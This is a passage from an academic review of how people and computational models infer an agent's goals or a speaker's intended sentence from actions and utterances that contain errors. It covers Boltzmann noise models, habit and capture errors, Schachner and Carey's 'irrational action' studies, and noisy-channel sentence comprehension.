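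### Agent models written by language models

Researchers specified all these models by hand, including the possible goals and the rules of each task. Some newer systems give that work to a language model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe a system that reads a story and a question about a character's mind, then builds a model to answer it. The language model extracts the events, suggests what the character might see, believe or want, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The system starts with few variables and considers only the latest event. It adds more of either when its answer is too uncertain, scoring each candidate model *M* by

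$$U(M)=-H(M)-\alpha\,|M|$$

where *H* measures the uncertainty of the answer, |*M*| is the number of hidden variables and α is a small penalty for each one.

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The system's first model left out her actions and gave a 50 per cent probability that she believes the roses are still fresh. The probability rose to 97 per cent once the system added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet.

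Kavya's error is a planning mistake caused by a false belief, and AutoToM can represent it because belief is one of its variables. It has no variable for a slip, a lapse or a limited search. It prompts the language model to judge whether an action is likely given the character's goal and belief. The instructions describe actions that conflict with the belief as very unlikely, unless the character wants to hinder someone. If Kavya had seen the damage and then picked up the wrong bunch out of habit, AutoToM would probably infer that she thought the roses were fresh.

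Adding slips to the list of variables might not help. Confident answers score higher, and allowing for slips usually makes an answer less certain because it gives the observer another way to explain the same action. So the system would tend to leave the new variable out even when the character had slipped.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the published version of AutoToM outperformed earlier methods and large reasoning models on five sets of test questions. Those questions are mostly about beliefs and goals, so good scores are not evidence that a system can tell a slip from a lapse.

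*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that might describe how someone behaves, for example while doing household chores. Each program predicts one action in each situation, and the method spreads a small error probability evenly over all the others. Alanqary and colleagues use the same rule for slips, but they also model goal and planning errors separately. A program could describe a bad habit as easily as a sensible routine, but it would not mark the habit as an error.

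*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together, and uses one Boltzmann setting to account for all other departures from the best action. The hypotheses in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) combine goals, rewards, costs and beliefs. Both systems restore Pollack's distinction between what the agent believes and what the observer knows, but they don't separate the causes of error that Alanqary and colleagues separate.

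### The case for a single noise setting

A researcher can reasonably choose not to model each kind of error separately. The Boltzmann model has one parameter to fit, while the full model for the block-stacking task has five. The full model also requires the researcher to decide how goals become garbled and how the agent estimates distances, and either assumption could be wrong about how people err.

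A single noise setting also works well for brief errors. When an agent in the block-stacking task planned badly but had to undo only one or two actions, the Boltzmann model's inferences about the goal still closely matched people's. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that such short detours look much like random wrong actions. The colour game results seem similar, since a model of limited reasoning predicted the speaker's meaning about as well as plain noise did.

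The simplicity is partly deceptive, however, because the best noise setting can vary greatly between tasks. The setting that best fitted people's judgements was 0.125 in the maze and 2.0 in the block-stacking task. A move that wastes a step is 88 per cent as probable as the best move at 0.125, but only 14 per cent as probable at 2.0. The full model kept the same slip rate and distribution of budgets in both tasks, but it also needed some adjustment, with its search noise changing from 0.5 to 0.02.

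The size of the problem determines whether a single noise setting is easier to compute with. A Boltzmann observer must calculate the value of every state for every goal before it starts, but each new action then takes almost no further computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared a Boltzmann observer with their planning model on a 125-state task in which a taxi carries a passenger across a grid. The Boltzmann observer needed about 2 seconds of preparation, and the planning model needed 13. Three quarters of the way through each journey, the Boltzmann observer ranked the true goal first in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for the planning model.

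In the maze, which has around 100,000 states, the result was the opposite. The Boltzmann observer did no better than chance even after 55 minutes of preparation, while the planning model took about 3 seconds and ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases. The Boltzmann observer's failure was mainly computational. A version given the agents' paths in advance, which could concentrate its computation on the relevant states, reached 80 per cent.

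A detailed error model can be useful without being exactly right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their planning model on agents that planned differently from its assumptions. In the maze, its accuracy three quarters of the way through was 73 per cent when its assumptions were correct, 53 per cent for agents that gave up planning much sooner than the model assumed, and 58 per cent for simulated Boltzmann agents. For five real people, whose way of planning was not specified, it was 79 per cent.

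## Experiments on judging the goals of agents who err

Alanqary and colleagues tested their model against people's judgements in two tasks, the maze of locked gems and the stacks of lettered blocks. In both, participants watched an agent and judged which goal it was pursuing. The researchers designed the agents' movements to include particular mistakes. They analysed answers from 18 people who saw 16 trajectories in the maze task, and from 27 people in the block task.

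### A wasted key and a misspelled word

In one maze trial, the agent wastes its only key on the first of two locked doors and can no longer reach the gem behind them. People still thought the agent wanted that gem. The full model also inferred this, whereas the Boltzmann model shifted towards a gem that the agent could still reach.

Alanqary and colleagues also ran lesioned models, copies of the full model with one source of error removed. In a copy where agents always plan far enough ahead, the wasted key can only be a slip, so it is weak evidence that any particular gem is the agent's goal.

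In the word task, people judged that an agent that stacked "paer" was trying to spell "pear". The full model also inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap". Without goal confusion, the full model would have to attribute "paer" to a short-sighted plan or several slips in a row, although the agent stacked the letters as if nothing were wrong.

Across all trials, the full model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the word task. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the probabilities and judgements have in common, about three quarters in each task.

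A later, larger experiment supports the result for the wasted key. In the preregistered Sokoban study by Zhang and colleagues, some of the goals were impossible from the start. The researchers analysed data from 95 of their 100 participants. Before the player moved, people slightly preferred a possible goal to an impossible one, giving it an average probability of 0.59. But when the player's move pointed towards the impossible goal, people came to favour that one. After people saw an informative move, whether the player could reach the goal made almost no difference to their answers.

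People's initial preference may have been for easy goals rather than possible ones. Zhang and colleagues gave each goal a difficulty score *s*, equal to 5 plus the number of moves in its shortest solution. An impossible goal got the same score as the hardest possible goal, which needed 26 moves. The prior for goal A is then

$$P(A)=\frac{s_B}{s_A+s_B}$$

If A is five moves away and B is impossible, the scores are 10 and 31, so A starts with a probability of 31/41, or 76 per cent. This formula's results had a correlation of 0.91 with people's starting guesses. The formula treats an impossible goal as a very difficult one, which an agent might still try to reach.

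The participants had reason to think so, because when they played the puzzles themselves, they took about 15 steps on average to realise that a goal was impossible. Their judgements fitted a model of a player who plans along the way much better than a model of one who works out the whole solution before moving.

The Sokoban player pursues a goal that was never possible, whereas the agent in the maze makes its own goal impossible to reach. Zhang and colleagues also included trials in which the player gave up and declared the puzzle unsolvable, which reminded participants that people sometimes attempt impossible goals. Still, both experiments are good evidence that people don't rule out a goal merely because the agent can't achieve it.

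### Where simpler models did better

The overall correlations don't show how the results differed by kind of error. Simpler models matched people's judgements better than the full model did on maze trials with action errors and on word-task trials with short planning errors.

The full model has a separate term for slips, so the action-error trials should have been among its best if that term captured how people reason about slips, but they weren't. Perhaps one wasted step reveals so little about the goal that almost any rule for noise works, and the full model's added complexity only creates more chances for wrong predictions. The full model is more useful when an error lasts for many actions or can't be undone, as with the wasted key.

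With 16 trajectories in the maze, there can be only a handful for each kind of error, so one unusual trajectory could change how the models rank for that kind. Asking people about the same trajectory at several points gives more ratings, but those ratings are not independent. Alanqary and colleagues also fitted the models' settings to the same judgements they used to compare the models, and the full model has more settings to adjust. Small differences between models are therefore hard to interpret, though none of this makes the results wrong.

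Averaging people's answers can also hide disagreement. Suppose nine of the 18 people are certain that the agent wants the red gem and the other nine are certain that it wants the yellow one. The average is 50 per cent for each gem, as if all 18 were undecided. A model that gives each gem 50 per cent would fit this average perfectly, even though nobody gave that answer. Researchers would need the individual answers to tell whether some people make allowances for bad planning and others don't.

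A mismatch between people and a model can also come from the observer's own limits. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others’ Intentions in Complex Situations*, argue that people depart from perfect inverse planning in some complex tasks, for example when many plans could reach the same goal. An observer who hasn't noticed the second locked door will think the agent is making good progress, and will correctly infer that it wants the gem without allowing for mistakes. In this trial, an observer who is short-sighted and one who recognizes that the agent is short-sighted will reach the same answer, at least until the agent gets stuck.

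Nobody appears to have repeated the two experiments with new participants. A related study, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), found that a Bayesian model could explain people's judgements about the goals of cooperating teams. However, its agents followed the Boltzmann rule, and the researchers say they left out the kind of bounded rationality that Alanqary and colleagues modelled. The model's success is therefore not evidence for or against separate kinds of error.

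### Naming the mistake

Alanqary and colleagues concluded that people distinguish between these types of error. This could mean only that people can still recognise a goal when the agent errs on the way to it, and the evidence for that is good. It could also mean that people's judgements about goals depend on where the error came from, roughly as the full model's do. The correlations support this, apart from the exceptions for slips and short planning errors. Or it could mean that people can name the type of error they have seen.

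The experiments offer little support for the claim about naming the type of mistake. Participants mainly answered questions about goals and were asked about mistakes only in follow-up questions. When there was a mistake, they detected it 81 per cent of the time in one task and 70 per cent in the other. But they correctly identified action mistakes only 20 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for someone guessing at random among mistaken goals, plans and actions.

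So people often knew that something had gone wrong without knowing that it was a slip. This may help explain why the full model did relatively poorly on action errors in the maze. If people don't recognise a slip, there is no particular reason for their judgements to follow a model that treats it as one.

The low figure may reflect the trials as much as the participants. An agent that takes one step in the wrong direction and comes back could have slipped, or it could have started on a poor plan and reconsidered. Even an ideal observer might favour the wrong explanation, because the researchers label each error by how they produced the movement, and the movement itself may not reveal that. A fairer test would compare people's answers with the probabilities that a model assigns to each kind of error given the same movements. If the model assigns similar probabilities to each kind, people have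 not overlooked evidence that would tell them apart.

Neither task included memory lapses. To test for these, the researchers could have shown an agent that goes to fetch two keys, picks up one and walks past the other. People might well say that it forgot, but the experiments didn't test whether they would, or whether they would still identify the right gem.

### Habits and accidents

People can explain an error much better when they know something about the agent's past. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) told participants about a man starting a new job. He learns that his office door gets stuck if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. He turns it counter-clockwise anyway, trapping a co-worker in the office for the rest of the day.

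The researchers then asked 41 people whether he had done it because he was used to turning knobs that way, by accident, or to trap his co-worker. Each person judged two versions of the story. When the knobs in the man's home also turned counter-clockwise, 32 people chose habit, eight chose accident and one chose the trap. When the knobs at home turned clockwise, 27 chose accident, nine chose habit and five chose the trap. The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked another 40 people.

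The movement was the same in both versions, so people's answers changed only because of what they knew about the man's home. They mostly recognised a capture error when he had a habit that could have caused it, and another kind of error when he didn't. This is a much clearer success than the 20 per cent for action mistakes in the maze and word tasks, where the agents had no habits for people to know about.

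The door task was easier in other ways too. The story made the man's proper goal obvious, and the researchers supplied the explanations. Their options also left out the possibility that he forgot the warning. Someone who believed this might have chosen "accident", or might have chosen "habit" because a person who forgets a warning does what he usually does. The answers therefore show that people can separate habit from other errors, but not that they can separate slips from lapses.

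In another version, 41 people predicted which way the man would turn the knob, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). If he had counter-clockwise knobs at home and was rushing to a meeting, the average answer was 33, so people expected the error. If he had plenty of time and hesitated at the door, the average rose to 64. When his knobs at home turned clockwise, hesitation made no difference. People thus seem to assume that someone who stops to think is less likely to make a capture error.

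People don't apply this understanding of habit everywhere. Gershman and colleagues also showed 264 participants a map much like the fish buyer's, in which an agent travels between work and home along the shortest route, and one day a shortcut opens. Some participants first saw the agent take the old route twice, and others saw it eight times. Of those who saw two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, as did 86 per cent of those who saw eight.

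These predictions probably underestimate habit. The researchers cite studies of virtual mazes in which, after nine trips along one route, most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts. But once participants learned that the agent had kept to the old route, many mentioned habit or routine in their explanations, 43 per cent after two trips and 57 per cent after eight.

The wording of the question also affected people's estimates. The researchers told 51 people that an agent might miss the shortcut because he had formed a habit, and asked how likely this was after different numbers of trips. The estimates rose with the number of trips, although the average was still below 50 per cent after 20 trips. When the researchers asked another 33 people without mentioning habit, the number of trips made no significant difference.

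People therefore understand how habits cause errors, but they often need a prompt before they use that understanding. This suggests that the neighbour watching the driver may think of habit only after learning that the driver wanted fish, though the idea would be more useful while working out what he wanted. Gershman and colleagues speculate that people think finding one's way requires planning, whereas turning a door knob is obviously routine.

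### When the movement becomes the goal

In all these tasks, the observer has some idea of what the agent could reasonably want. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, studied what people conclude when no such goal fits the actions. They showed 128 adults an animation of a character, Tim, who jumps, moves left and back again, jumps, moves right and back again, jumps and moves left. Of these adults, 102 saw Tim do this in an empty space, and the other 26 saw the same movements among coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim appeared to be putting each ball in the box of its own colour.

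All 128 people said Tim's actions were intentional. The researchers then asked an open question, "What was Tim's intention?" Everyone who had seen the balls said he was sorting them. Of those who had seen the empty space, 50 of 102 said his goal was to make the movements, for example to jump and slide from side to side. Another 33 named an outside goal, and some of them invented things not in the picture, such as an object above him that he was trying to reach. Only two said he had no intention.

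People's expectations agreed with these answers. Schachner and Carey showed one more movement and asked whether it was what people had predicted. Among those who thought the movements were the goal, 36 of 43 expected Tim to continue the pattern. Among those who watched the same video but named an outside goal, 15 of 26 did, which is close to chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether people had described the movements only because they had no idea what Tim wanted and felt obliged to write something. They asked 62 people "What was Tim keeping secret?", a question the video didn't answer. Most said that they didn't know or that he had no secret, and nobody said that the movements were the secret. Thirty of the 62 had watched a version in which Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. None of them took the movements as his goal, compared with 14 of the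 30 who saw him move by himself and judged his movements intentional.

A third experiment was closer to the problem of an agent who errs. Tim held a star, and a box with a star on it stood on the other side of the screen. In the simplest version, he jumped twice towards the box and stopped. In the others, he then jumped away again, with up to five sets of jumps in total. The table gives the number of people, out of 30 in each group, who named each kind of goal. Some people named more than one, and others gave different answers, such as that Tim was entertaining himself.

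| Tim's movements | Goal was the movement | Goal was outside, such as the box |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | 0 | 28 |
| Towards, away | 10 | 12 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 | 15 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 | 16 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 | 14 |

One retreat from the box led a third of people to give up on outside goals or at least consider that the movement itself might be the goal. Further retreats had no clear effect. If people had treated each jump away from the box as a separate slip, the evidence against the box being the goal should have grown with every retreat. They seem instead to have looked for one explanation of the whole performance. However, with 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gradual increase.

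Many people still thought Tim wanted to do something with the box. Among the examples Schachner and Carey give, one person said he was hesitating and another said he might have been scared. Others thought he was teasing the box. None of these examples describes the retreat as a mistake.

The researchers explain the results with Bayes' rule. Any sequence of movements fits the goal of making exactly those movements, so that goal always has a high likelihood. But there are an enormous number of such goals, and they share whatever prior probability people give to moving for its own sake, so each gets very little.

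Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an observer gives a 95 per cent prior to the box and 5 per cent to movement for its own sake, divided equally among 1,000 patterns. Each pattern then has a prior of 0.00005. If Tim goes straight to the box, as he would with a probability of 0.9 if he wanted it, the box wins easily:

$$\frac{0.95\times0.9}{0.00005\times1}=17{,}100$$

If he hops back and forth in a way that has only one chance in 100,000 when he wants the box, the balance reverses:

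$$\frac{0.95\times0.00001}{0.00005\times1}=0.19$$

The pattern is now about five times as probable as the box. An observer with a better error model might avoid this conclusion. If some common kind of error produced the same hopping one time in a thousand, the box would again be more probable, by 19 to 1.

This helps to reconcile the experiment with the wasted key. An agent that wants the locked gem and doesn't look far ahead would do exactly what people saw, so the error fits the goal. But it is hard to think of even a bad plan that would make someone who wants to reach a box approach it and retreat twice. Slips don't explain this behavior either, because the jumps looked deliberate, and 150 of the 154 participants said they were.

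The questions also differed. Alanqary and colleagues gave people a set of goals to judge, which did not include opening a door for its own sake. Schachner and Carey let people answer freely but asked about Tim's intention, which may have discouraged them from mentioning errors. We therefore don't know how many people in the maze task would have said the agent's odd behaviour was its goal if allowed to, or how many of the people who watched Tim would have chosen a mistake from a list.

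### Messages and mannerisms

Inefficient movement can also suggest a goal that involves somebody else. In *Movement as a message*, Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2018) told 30 people that a helicopter crew can use an infrared camera to follow an anthropologist walking on a remote island. On some days the anthropologist walks in a prearranged pattern to request supplies, and on others the walking is just part of the day's work. Participants watched 23 paths and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each was to be a message.

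The researchers measured the efficiency of a path by dividing the shortest distance between its ends by the distance walked. A straight line scores 1, and a path that returns to its starting point scores 0. The less efficient a path was, the more people thought it was a message, with a correlation of −0.80.

To test whether people were responding to complicated shapes, the researchers showed another 30 people the same paths with and without lakes on both sides. The lakes left the shape unchanged but gave the anthropologist a practical reason to walk that way. The average rating fell from 4.64 without the lakes to 2.99 with them. In a third experiment, repeating a path also made it look more like a message, even when the total distance stayed the same.

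All this is sensible in a story about signals, especially since the researchers had said that about half of the paths contained one. The participants had no reason to consider that the anthropologist might be lost. But the results show how readily people treat wasted effort as evidence of a purpose when the situation suggests one. Repetition is particularly persuasive, and some real errors involve repetition, as when the diarists repeated a step they had already done.

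Whether movement looks wasteful may depend on who is moving. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020) found that people quickly learn an agent's mannerisms and discount them when interpreting its actions. In a free-response task, whether people explained extra movement by a goal depended more on how efficient the path was for that agent than on its objective efficiency. If viewers had already seen Tim hop back and forth on every errand, they might have discounted the hopping and said that he wanted to put the star in the box.

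## Experiments on what a speaker meant to say

In one of Norman's incidents, a person protested about a "hair comb" and the companion understood that the person meant the scissors. The companion had to infer the intended words from the wrong ones, which is much like inferring a goal from a wrong action. The intended sentence corresponds to the goal and the spoken words to the behaviour, and the speaker may have slipped between the two. Sentences are easier to experiment with than journeys, because a researcher can add or remove one small word and then ask people what they think the sentence meant.

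### The noisy-channel formula

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether readers make this inference in the way that Bayes' rule prescribes. Engineers call a connection that can corrupt a message a noisy channel, and the formula takes its name from that:

$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i)\,P(s_i \to s_p)$$

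Here $s_p$ is the sentence the listener perceives and $s_i$ is a sentence the speaker might have intended. The prior $P(s_i)$ is high for sentences that make sense and use common grammar. The term $P(s_i \to s_p)$ is the probability that the intended sentence would turn into the perceived one. This is the listener's error model, which psycholinguists call the noise model.

Take one of the sentences from the experiments, "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Read literally, the candle receives a daughter. The speaker may have intended "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" and dropped a word. Suppose that the sensible sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the strange one for a speaker to intend. Suppose also that one sentence in 100 loses a word, and that each of the eight words is equally likely to go. The chance of losing "to" is then 1 in 800. The literal reading needs no error,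 so its noise term is close to 1:

$$\frac{P(\text{dropped "to"})}{P(\text{meant literally})}\approx 1{,}000\times\frac{1}{800}=1.25$$

The listener should give the sensible reading a probability of about 56 per cent. If errors were twice as common, this would rise to 71 per cent. If instead the speaker were known for saying strange things, so that the sensible sentence was only 500 times as likely as the strange one, it would fall to 38 per cent.

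To make sense of "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", a listener must instead assume that the speaker added a "to". A particular addition is less likely than a particular deletion, because a speaker can drop only the words in the sentence but could add almost any word. Gibson and his co-authors call this asymmetry the Bayesian size principle. Suppose that one sentence in 100 gains a word, in one of eight equally likely places, and that "to" makes up one in 40 of the words people add. The chance of this error is then 1 in 32,000, and the sensible reading has a probability of only 3 per cent.

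### Missing words and extra words

Participants read sentences online and answered a yes-or-no question about each. For the sentence about the candle, the question was whether the daughter received something. Readers who answered "no" had followed the grammar, while those who answered "yes" had in effect put the missing word back.

Gibson (2016), in the slides for the talk *Language processing over a noisy channel*, reports that readers took an implausible sentence literally 56.1 per cent of the time when adding or deleting one word would make it sensible. They did so 93.4 per cent of the time when the repair needed two changes, as in "The ball kicked the girl" for "The ball was kicked by the girl". As expected, they kept to the literal meaning less often when a word seemed to be missing (46.0 per cent) than when there seemed to be one too many (66.1 per cent).

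The formula predicts the direction of that last difference, but its size is harder to explain. With the invented numbers above, readers should almost never have repaired an extra word, but they did so about a third of the time. They may think speakers are especially prone to adding prepositions. Averages can also mislead, since some participants in such experiments read nearly everything literally and others repair nearly everything.

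The researchers then changed the other sentences people read. In the original version, 10 of the 80 sentences were implausible. When the researchers put obvious errors into 30 of the other 70, literal readings of the one-change sentences fell from 56.1 to 42.7 per cent. When they instead raised the share of implausible but grammatical sentences from 12.5 to 31.25 per cent, literal readings rose to 72.6 per cent.

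Garbled sentences made readers think the writer made errors, whereas well-formed nonsense made them think the writer meant to be strange. Someone inferring a goal from actions needs to make the same distinction. When Pierre, the man in Roy's kitchen example, puts pasta in the water, it is probably another error if he has often ruined his tea, but probably not if he has often cooked odd dishes successfully.

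Counting added and deleted words is too simple a way to predict how readers will repair a sentence. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* that readers often reinterpret "The package fell from the floor to the table", which would take four additions and deletions to repair but only one swap. Yet readers rarely seem to consider swapping "ball" and "girl" to repair "The ball kicked the girl", though that is also a single slip of the tongue. They suggest that people find a swap unlikely when it crosses the main verb, perhaps because a speaker who had said "The ball kicked" would notice the mistake before finishing the sentence.

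Their own experiments in Mandarin are consistent with this. Participants departed from the literal meaning most often when one small unit was missing or extra, less often when the repair was a swap across a preposition, and least often when the swap was across the main verb. If that explanation is right, listeners take into account which errors a speaker would catch. The neighbour in the driving example reasoned similarly when he treated an immediate U-turn as a sign of a slip.

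### Expecting a particular kind of error

A reader who meets many errors could raise a single estimate of how error-prone the writer is, much as the Boltzmann model has a single noise setting, or could learn which errors this writer makes. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues (2018) tested these two possibilities with 293 people, then repeated the experiment with 880 in a preregistered replication.

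Participants saw 95 sentences and were told that these were transcripts of someone's speech and might contain errors. They retyped each sentence, changing it if they thought the speaker had meant something else. Sixty sentences were ordinary, 15 were implausible test sentences, and the other 20 differed between five groups. One group saw these 20 with deletions, such as a fireman rescuing a bystander "in the nick time". Another saw them with insertions ("to in the nick of time"), and a third with swaps ("in the time of nick"). A fourth group saw a mixture of all three, and the fifth saw no errors.

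The test sentences allowed more than one repair. Someone who reads "The oven cleaned the grandmother" can swap the nouns or add words to make "The oven was cleaned by the grandmother." Overall, people in the larger experiment inferred a swap in 54 per cent of cases, a missing word in 27 per cent and an extra word in 12 per cent.

The table compares the odds of two kinds of repair in that experiment with those in the mixed group. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

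| Errors people had met | Odds of inferring a missing word | Odds of inferring a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 3.8* | 0.5* |
| Insertions | 3.6* | 0.5* |
| Swaps | 0.5 | 2.3* |
| None | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The four groups exposed to errors all encountered the same number, so a single estimate of the error rate can't explain why they made different repairs. The effect of swaps appeared in both experiments, but the effect of deletions was significant only in the larger one. The main analysis found no reliable change in how often people inferred an extra word, a repair they rarely made in any group.

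However, the readers did not distinguish all three kinds of error. Seeing extra words made them more willing to infer missing ones, almost as much as seeing missing words did. Ryskin and colleagues tentatively suggest that readers guessed at the source of the errors and then expected other errors from the same source. Someone typing a transcript in a hurry might both leave words out and add stray ones, while a swap seems more likely to come from a speaker who planned the sentence carelessly.

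Practice could explain part of the result, since participants had to fix the 20 flawed sentences themselves and may have repeated the corrections they had been making. It doesn't explain why participants who saw extra words, and so had practised removing words, became more likely to add them. That change is explained by participants making a guess about the typist.

The task probably encouraged repairs. Participants in the larger experiment edited at least 93 per cent of the test sentences, whereas Gibson's readers, who only answered questions, took even the one-change sentences literally more than half the time. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, compared these two tasks in German, where the word for "the" shows who does what. "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" means that the bone ate the dachshund. If the writer swapped "den" and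 "der" by mistake, the intended meaning was that the dachshund ate the bone.

When Bader and Meng asked yes-or-no questions, people often gave the sensible reading to sentences like this one. They rarely did so when the same absurd event was described in the usual order, with the bone first, as the subject. Swapping the two articles makes the first sentence more sensible and puts its subject first, a word order that is nearly seven times as common. In the other sentence, the same swap would produce the rarer order. Swapping the nouns would have fixed either sentence equally well, so people answering questions were apparently not considering that swap, though people often made it when asked to correct the sentences.

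Bader and Meng think that people in the two tasks assign different priors to implausible sentences, because a request for corrections implies that the writer didn't mean those sentences. This weakens any claim about how often listeners infer particular errors in conversation. It doesn't invalidate the comparison between groups in the transcript experiment, because all the groups had the same instructions.

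Some psychologists don't accept that readers weigh possible errors at all. Some argue that people settle quickly on a meaning that is usually good enough, and others that people understand the literal sentence correctly but answer the question wrongly. Quick, shallow reading would explain why someone thinks the daughter got the candle. It less easily explains why readers correct sentences differently after seeing a different kind of error.

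People's expectations about errors may also reflect the errors that speakers make. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, examined sentences such as "The cause of the problems were investigated." The speaker could have meant "causes" or "was". Speakers often produce a plural verb after a singular subject when a plural noun stands between them, so "was" is a good guess. If "problems" is replaced with "problem", there is no plural noun to prompt the error, and "causes" becomes more plausible. People's corrections depended on how probable the repaired sentences were and on how often speakers make each error. Similarly, an observer may know that a driver is more likely to turn by mistake onto his usual road than onto an unfamiliar one.

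### Who is speaking and who is listening

In experiments that Gibson describes, listeners were more willing to replace the literal meaning of an implausible sentence with a sensible one when the speaker had a foreign accent. Two people each recorded the sentences with and without an accent. The effect was about 20 per cent for sentences about giving and about 15 per cent for those like "The businessman benefited the tax law." There was no significant difference for sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", presumably because listeners thought them too far from anything sensible, even for someone speaking a second language.

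The same person spoke both versions, so the result can't come from a difference between two people's voices. It could come from difficulty hearing, though, because accented speech can be harder to make out. A listener who isn't sure whether the speaker said "to" has a reason to supply it without thinking the speaker made a mistake.

*Comprehending non-native speakers* (2015) proposes that people process language differently when the speaker is not a native speaker. Ryskin, Futrell and their colleagues point out that Russians speaking English tend to leave out "the" and "a", while French speakers may put an adjective on the wrong side of its noun. In principle, a listener who knew this could supply a missing article for the Russian and reorder words for the French speaker. The recordings did not test for such differences. They show that an accent makes listeners more forgiving, and the experiment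 with the transcripts shows that readers can learn a pattern of errors, but no participant had to do both.

A listener's own history also affects how they interpret a sentence. Some people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, rely heavily on plausibility. When they hear that a bunny chased a fox, they are more likely than other people to say that the fox did the chasing. Researchers long took this as a sign that the stroke had damaged the person's knowledge of grammar. But many people with aphasia can still identify ungrammatical sentences, and healthy people make similar errors when they are mentally overloaded.

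According to the noisy-channel account, people with aphasia still use grammar but trust the incoming words less. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, tested this with 28 people who had long-term aphasia after a stroke and 19 healthy people of similar age. An earlier test included only eight people with aphasia and presented the sentences aloud, which also strains memory. In the 2025 study, participants could reread each sentence as often as they liked while answering the question.

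Guessing was a further problem, because a person who guesses will give the nonliteral answer half the time without inferring anything. The researchers therefore treated each answer as coming either from a guess or from real reading. If someone guesses on a fraction γ of the questions, and otherwise reads literally with probability θ, then

$$P(\text{literal answer})=(1-\gamma)\,\theta+\frac{\gamma}{2}$$

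A person who guesses on a fifth of the questions and reads the rest literally 90 per cent of the time will give the literal answer only 82 per cent of the time. A researcher who didn't correct for guessing would conclude that this person made more than twice as many inferences as they actually did.

Even with the correction, people with aphasia made more inferences than the healthy participants. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: people with aphasia may have learned that they often mishear or misread, they hear their own speech errors, and other people may speak to them in a simplified way. In a separate group of 40 healthy adults, reading more errors led to more inferences, as in the earlier work. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people with aphasia adjusted in the same way. If their estimate of noise comes from years of misunderstanding, a few flawed sentences in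 a laboratory may not change it much.

The driving example excluded this kind of error, because the neighbour always saw correctly where the car went. A neighbour with poor eyesight would have to consider that the driver might have turned towards the fish store after all.

### Inferring the sentence and the error together

The formula requires a list of possible intended sentences, and in most of these experiments the researchers wrote the sentences so that one alternative was obvious. *A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing* (Clark, Hoover Vigly and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates its own alternatives as it processes each word. It uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to estimate which word a speaker would probably intend next. For each word, its error model allows six possibilities. The speaker may have said the word correctly, skipped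 it, inserted an unrelated one, or substituted a word that looks similar, has a related meaning or is another form of the same word.

Like the goal-inference model of Alanqary and colleagues, this model keeps a weighted sample of guesses. Each of its 64 guesses consists of the intended sentence so far and a list of the errors made in producing it. The model can also revise earlier decisions. In "The fires were quickly pumped up by the mechanic", nothing before "pumped up" suggests that "fires" is an error. After processing "pumped up", the model can go back and propose that the intended word was "tires".

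The researchers tested the model on sentences from three earlier experiments, without adjusting it to match people's answers. With the sentences about gifts and tax laws, it kept the literal meaning of nearly all the sensible ones and departed from it mainly when a word seemed to be missing. This difference arose because the model divides the probability of an insertion among all the words the speaker might have inserted, not because the researchers had specified that omissions are more common than insertions.

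Another test used the opening "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing". When the next word was "antidote" or "anecdotes", the model tended to infer an error, since both are close to "anecdote". When the next word was "hearse", the model mostly treated it as intended, even though it makes no sense there, because none of the errors in the model would turn a likely word into "hearse". The lack of an error that fits may also explain why people who watched Tim hop back and forth decided that hopping was his goal.

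The model did less well at predicting which word people would change in sentences with mismatched subjects and verbs. Its predictions correlated at 0.48 with people's preferences, whereas two halves of the human data correlated at 0.83 with each other. People evidently agree for reasons the model doesn't capture. It initially assumes that all five kinds of error are equally common, and it infers each word's error separately, so it can't represent an error caused by a nearby plural noun. It also leaves out swaps, the repair people chose most often when they corrected the transcripts. Because it treats each sentence separately, it can't learn a speaker's habits over time.

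### Where sentences and goals differ

The production errors in all these experiments resemble slips, because the speaker has a sound sentence in mind but produces it incorrectly. A dropped "to" could count as a lapse, since it looks like a skipped step, but no experiment gave readers a reason to attribute it to memory. The noise term also combines the speaker's errors with the typist's errors, background noise and the listener's mishearing. Readers can recover the right meaning without deciding among these sources, but an observer who wants to know whether an agent erred has to decide.

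The test sentences were also nearly all implausible, so readers had a reason to suspect an error. When a request makes sense as it stands, as it did when Norman's driver said "window" for "mirror", the formula predicts that the listener will take it literally. Errors that turn one reasonable message into another are the counterpart of a driver's habitual turn towards home, and these experiments provide little evidence about how listeners come to suspect them.

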